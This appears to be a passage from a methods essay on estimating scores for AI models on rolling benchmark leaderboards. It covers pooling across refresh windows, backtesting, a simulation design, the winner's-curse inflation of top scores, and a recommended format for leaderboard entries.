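Complete pooling had the best record before the sixth window. With that window included, λ = 0.7 is ahead by about 0.1, which means it gave the four results a joint probability only about 1.1 times as high. The backtest clearly rejects the flat prior as a forecaster but can't separate the others. A backtest of priors on τ would have the same weakness, since the first five windows would favour the narrowest prior and the sixth a wider one.

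The analyst should also check how often the forecast intervals contain the actual result, but four forecasts provide little evidence about that either. A rule whose 95% intervals cover only 80% of results would still cover all four 41% of the time. Thirty models would supply 120 forecasts, but these wouldn't be independent because all the models are tested on the same hard or easy windows.

A backtest also has to reflect how people use the score. If readers rely on a published score for three months, the analyst should test forecasts up to three windows ahead. The forecast windows should be clean for the model, because otherwise the backtest rewards a rule for predicting inflated scores.

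Because many values of λ fit about equally well, a maintainer could choose one that favours a particular model. Suppose a second model got 27 of 50 items right in every window, so it scores 54% at any λ. The second model leads the constructed model by 2.6 points at λ = 0.5, the two tie at 0.7, and the constructed model leads by 2.2 points at 0.9. Maintainers can prevent this by using one λ for all models, choosing it on the combined record, and publishing it before the next window opens.

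Clinical trials offer a precedent. Chen and colleagues point out that analysts can fully specify a prior from historical trials before they see the current data, which is useful in submissions to regulators. They also cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that lets analysts give earlier trial data less weight than contemporary data.

### A simulation design

In a simulation, the analyst knows the true score and can test a rule in situations that six real windows may never contain. Some results need no simulation. The table gives the typical error for today's score, in points, with six windows and a 7-point standard error. In the drifting condition, the true score falls by 2 points per window. In the abrupt condition, it falls by 10 points in the newest window. In the contaminated condition, exposure adds 10 points to the first four windows.

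| Estimate | Stable | Drifting | Abrupt change | Contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest window only | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Complete pooling | 2.9 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| Partial pooling, τ fixed at 3.1 points | 3.1 | 5.2 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Exponential weights, λ = 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Reference method of Oberst and colleagues | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 |

Exponential weighting does well in this table partly because all the problems are in the older windows or begin with the newest one. If the newest window were faulty, for example because of a broken test, the latest-window score would be distorted most.

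The formulas don't cover hierarchical models that estimate τ, robust mixtures, or rankings of many models. A simulation of these could use the following design:

- Generate right and wrong answers from the Rasch model for at least ten models, with item difficulties that all the models share. Use six windows of 50 items, then repeat with 24 windows and with 500 items per window.
- Apply the four conditions above. Vary the abrupt change and the exposure effect from 0 to 30 points, so that each method gets a curve of error against bias.
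- Fit the five estimates in the table, a hierarchical model with each of the three priors on τ used earlier, and a robust mixture.
- Run each setting 10,000 times, which gives an estimated coverage rate near 95% a standard error of about 0.2 points.

Oberst and colleagues plot such curves of error relative to the unbiased estimate, and save computation by adding different biases to the same simulated data. When answers are scored right or wrong, reusing the same random numbers for each bias has a similar effect.

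For every run, the analyst should record the errors for today's score and for the period average, the width of the 95% interval and whether it contains the truth. The analyst should also record the weight on old windows, whether the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold, and whether the top-ranked model is really the best. To check the code, the analyst should confirm that the simulated errors for fixed weights closely match those in the table. Some data should be generated in ways that none of the methods assumes, because each method looks best on data that fit its assumptions.

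### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, even when every model's score is unbiased. Sorting by score selects for luck as well as ability, so the model in first place has usually been lucky. The size of this winner's curse is the average amount by which the top model's score exceeds its true score.

Suppose five models are equally good and the paired difference between any two has a standard error of 7.1 points on a 50-item window. The top score on one window is then about 5.8 points too high on average. Complete pooling of six stable windows reduces this to 2.4 points. Exponential weighting with λ = 0.7 reduces it only to 2.8 points because its effective sample size is smaller.

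In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of tasks with replacement, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the new winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. Scaling this excess to the full number of tasks gives the adjustment for first place. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks. The two largest adjustments were 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench and 3.07 on the airline tasks of Tau2-Bench. These are the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, the size of one constructed window.

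On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues lowered both scores by 0.9 points to correct for luck in the choice of tasks. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. The data were insufficient to rank the 13 entries in the leading group. The corrected scores still include any gain from exposure to the tasks during training.

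The method assumes that tasks are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Xu and colleagues tested this assumption on SWE-bench Verified, first by keeping the mix of code repositories fixed and then by letting all tasks from one repository shift together. The adjustment stayed between 1.12 and 1.20 points (before averaging over the tie), but the leading group shrank from 13 entries to four in the second test. On Tau2-Bench's telecom tasks, grouping related tasks raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points. A pool of refresh windows violates the assumption more seriously, because difficulty and exposure change from window to window. Resampling within each window would keep the mix of windows fixed, but it would leave out the chance variation in which windows the pool contains.

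Pooling more tasks reduces the expected inflation slowly, since halving it takes about four times as many. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to bring it down to half a point. Extra tasks may not make a lead more convincing either. Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked whether leaders on ten public leaderboards had a meaningful margin, won on most tasks, and stayed ahead when a few tasks were removed. More than half of the comparisons among top models failed at least one check. On a 57-subject knowledge test, the failure rate was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57. Counting a lead as fragile if it fails any one of the three checks is a broad definition, but the checks are easy to apply to windows. For example, a leader has a weak claim to first place if it wins two windows out of six and owes its average to one of them.

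In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Shrinking every model's score towards a common distribution removed only 22% of this bias, while the resampling method removed 85%. Shrinkage probably removed so little because the 173 entries vary widely in quality, which makes the common distribution wide, and a score near the top then moves only slightly. Shrinking scores within a group of close competitors could remove more of the bias. The resampling method, however, lowers the winner's score too much when one model is clearly ahead.

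The leader of a benchmark can change often even when the models' abilities stay the same. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a live benchmark of forecasting models for time series, reports that first place alternated among four models over four weekly snapshots. If four models were equally good, luck alone would change the leader three weeks out of four on average. Publishing a new ranking every week also creates many chances to publish a false one. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) presents a method that limits the chance of reporting any false ordering across all pairs of models. The method is designed for a fixed benchmark, so using it on a rolling one would also require an assumption about how the gaps between models change over time.

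### What to publish

The case for publishing only the latest clean window is that the score means what readers think it means. It has no λ or prior to dispute, it doesn't lag when a model changes, and anyone can recompute it by counting right answers. It is also the better basis for a safety threshold, provided the decision uses the interval and not just the score. But the score is noisy. With 50 items, the interval is 28 points wide, and which models top the leaderboard in a given month depends mostly on luck.

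Pooling is the better choice for ranking models that haven't changed, especially through paired differences, and for describing performance over a period. It can also estimate today's score more accurately if the maintainers have reason to believe that the old windows are within the break-even limit. An unchanged model, harness and source of items are better evidence for this than the scores themselves.

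Small windows need care in either case. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to choose methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals at this size, prefers intervals for paired differences, and recommends reporting no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo also puts models in the same rank band when the data can't separate them. The warning about bootstrap intervals concerns scores, but it is also a reason to be cautious about Xu and colleagues' resampled rank intervals for their 50-task benchmarks.

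A leaderboard can serve both kinds of reader with one entry per model. The table uses the constructed data to show what an entry could contain.

| What to report | Entry for the constructed model |
|---|---|
| Latest clean window, with counts and interval | 22 of 50, or 44% (30% to 58%) |
| Pooled estimate of today's score | 54% (46% to 62%) |
| Pooling rule, published before the window opened | λ = 0.7 per monthly window |
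| Same estimate under other rules | 51.4% at λ = 0.5, 56.2% at λ = 0.9 |
| Latest window minus older windows | −15.6 points, standard error 7.7 |
| Paired difference from the nearest rival | 8 points behind model B, standard error 5.0 (windows 5 and 6) |
| Windows older than the training cutoff | none |
| Right answers in each window, oldest first | 31, 28, 33, 27, 30, 22 |

The entry also needs the version, host and settings of the tested system, and the leaderboard should include the winner's-curse adjustment for first place. The counts in the last row take up the least space and are probably the most useful part, because a reader who disagrees with the maintainers' λ can recalculate the pooled score from them.
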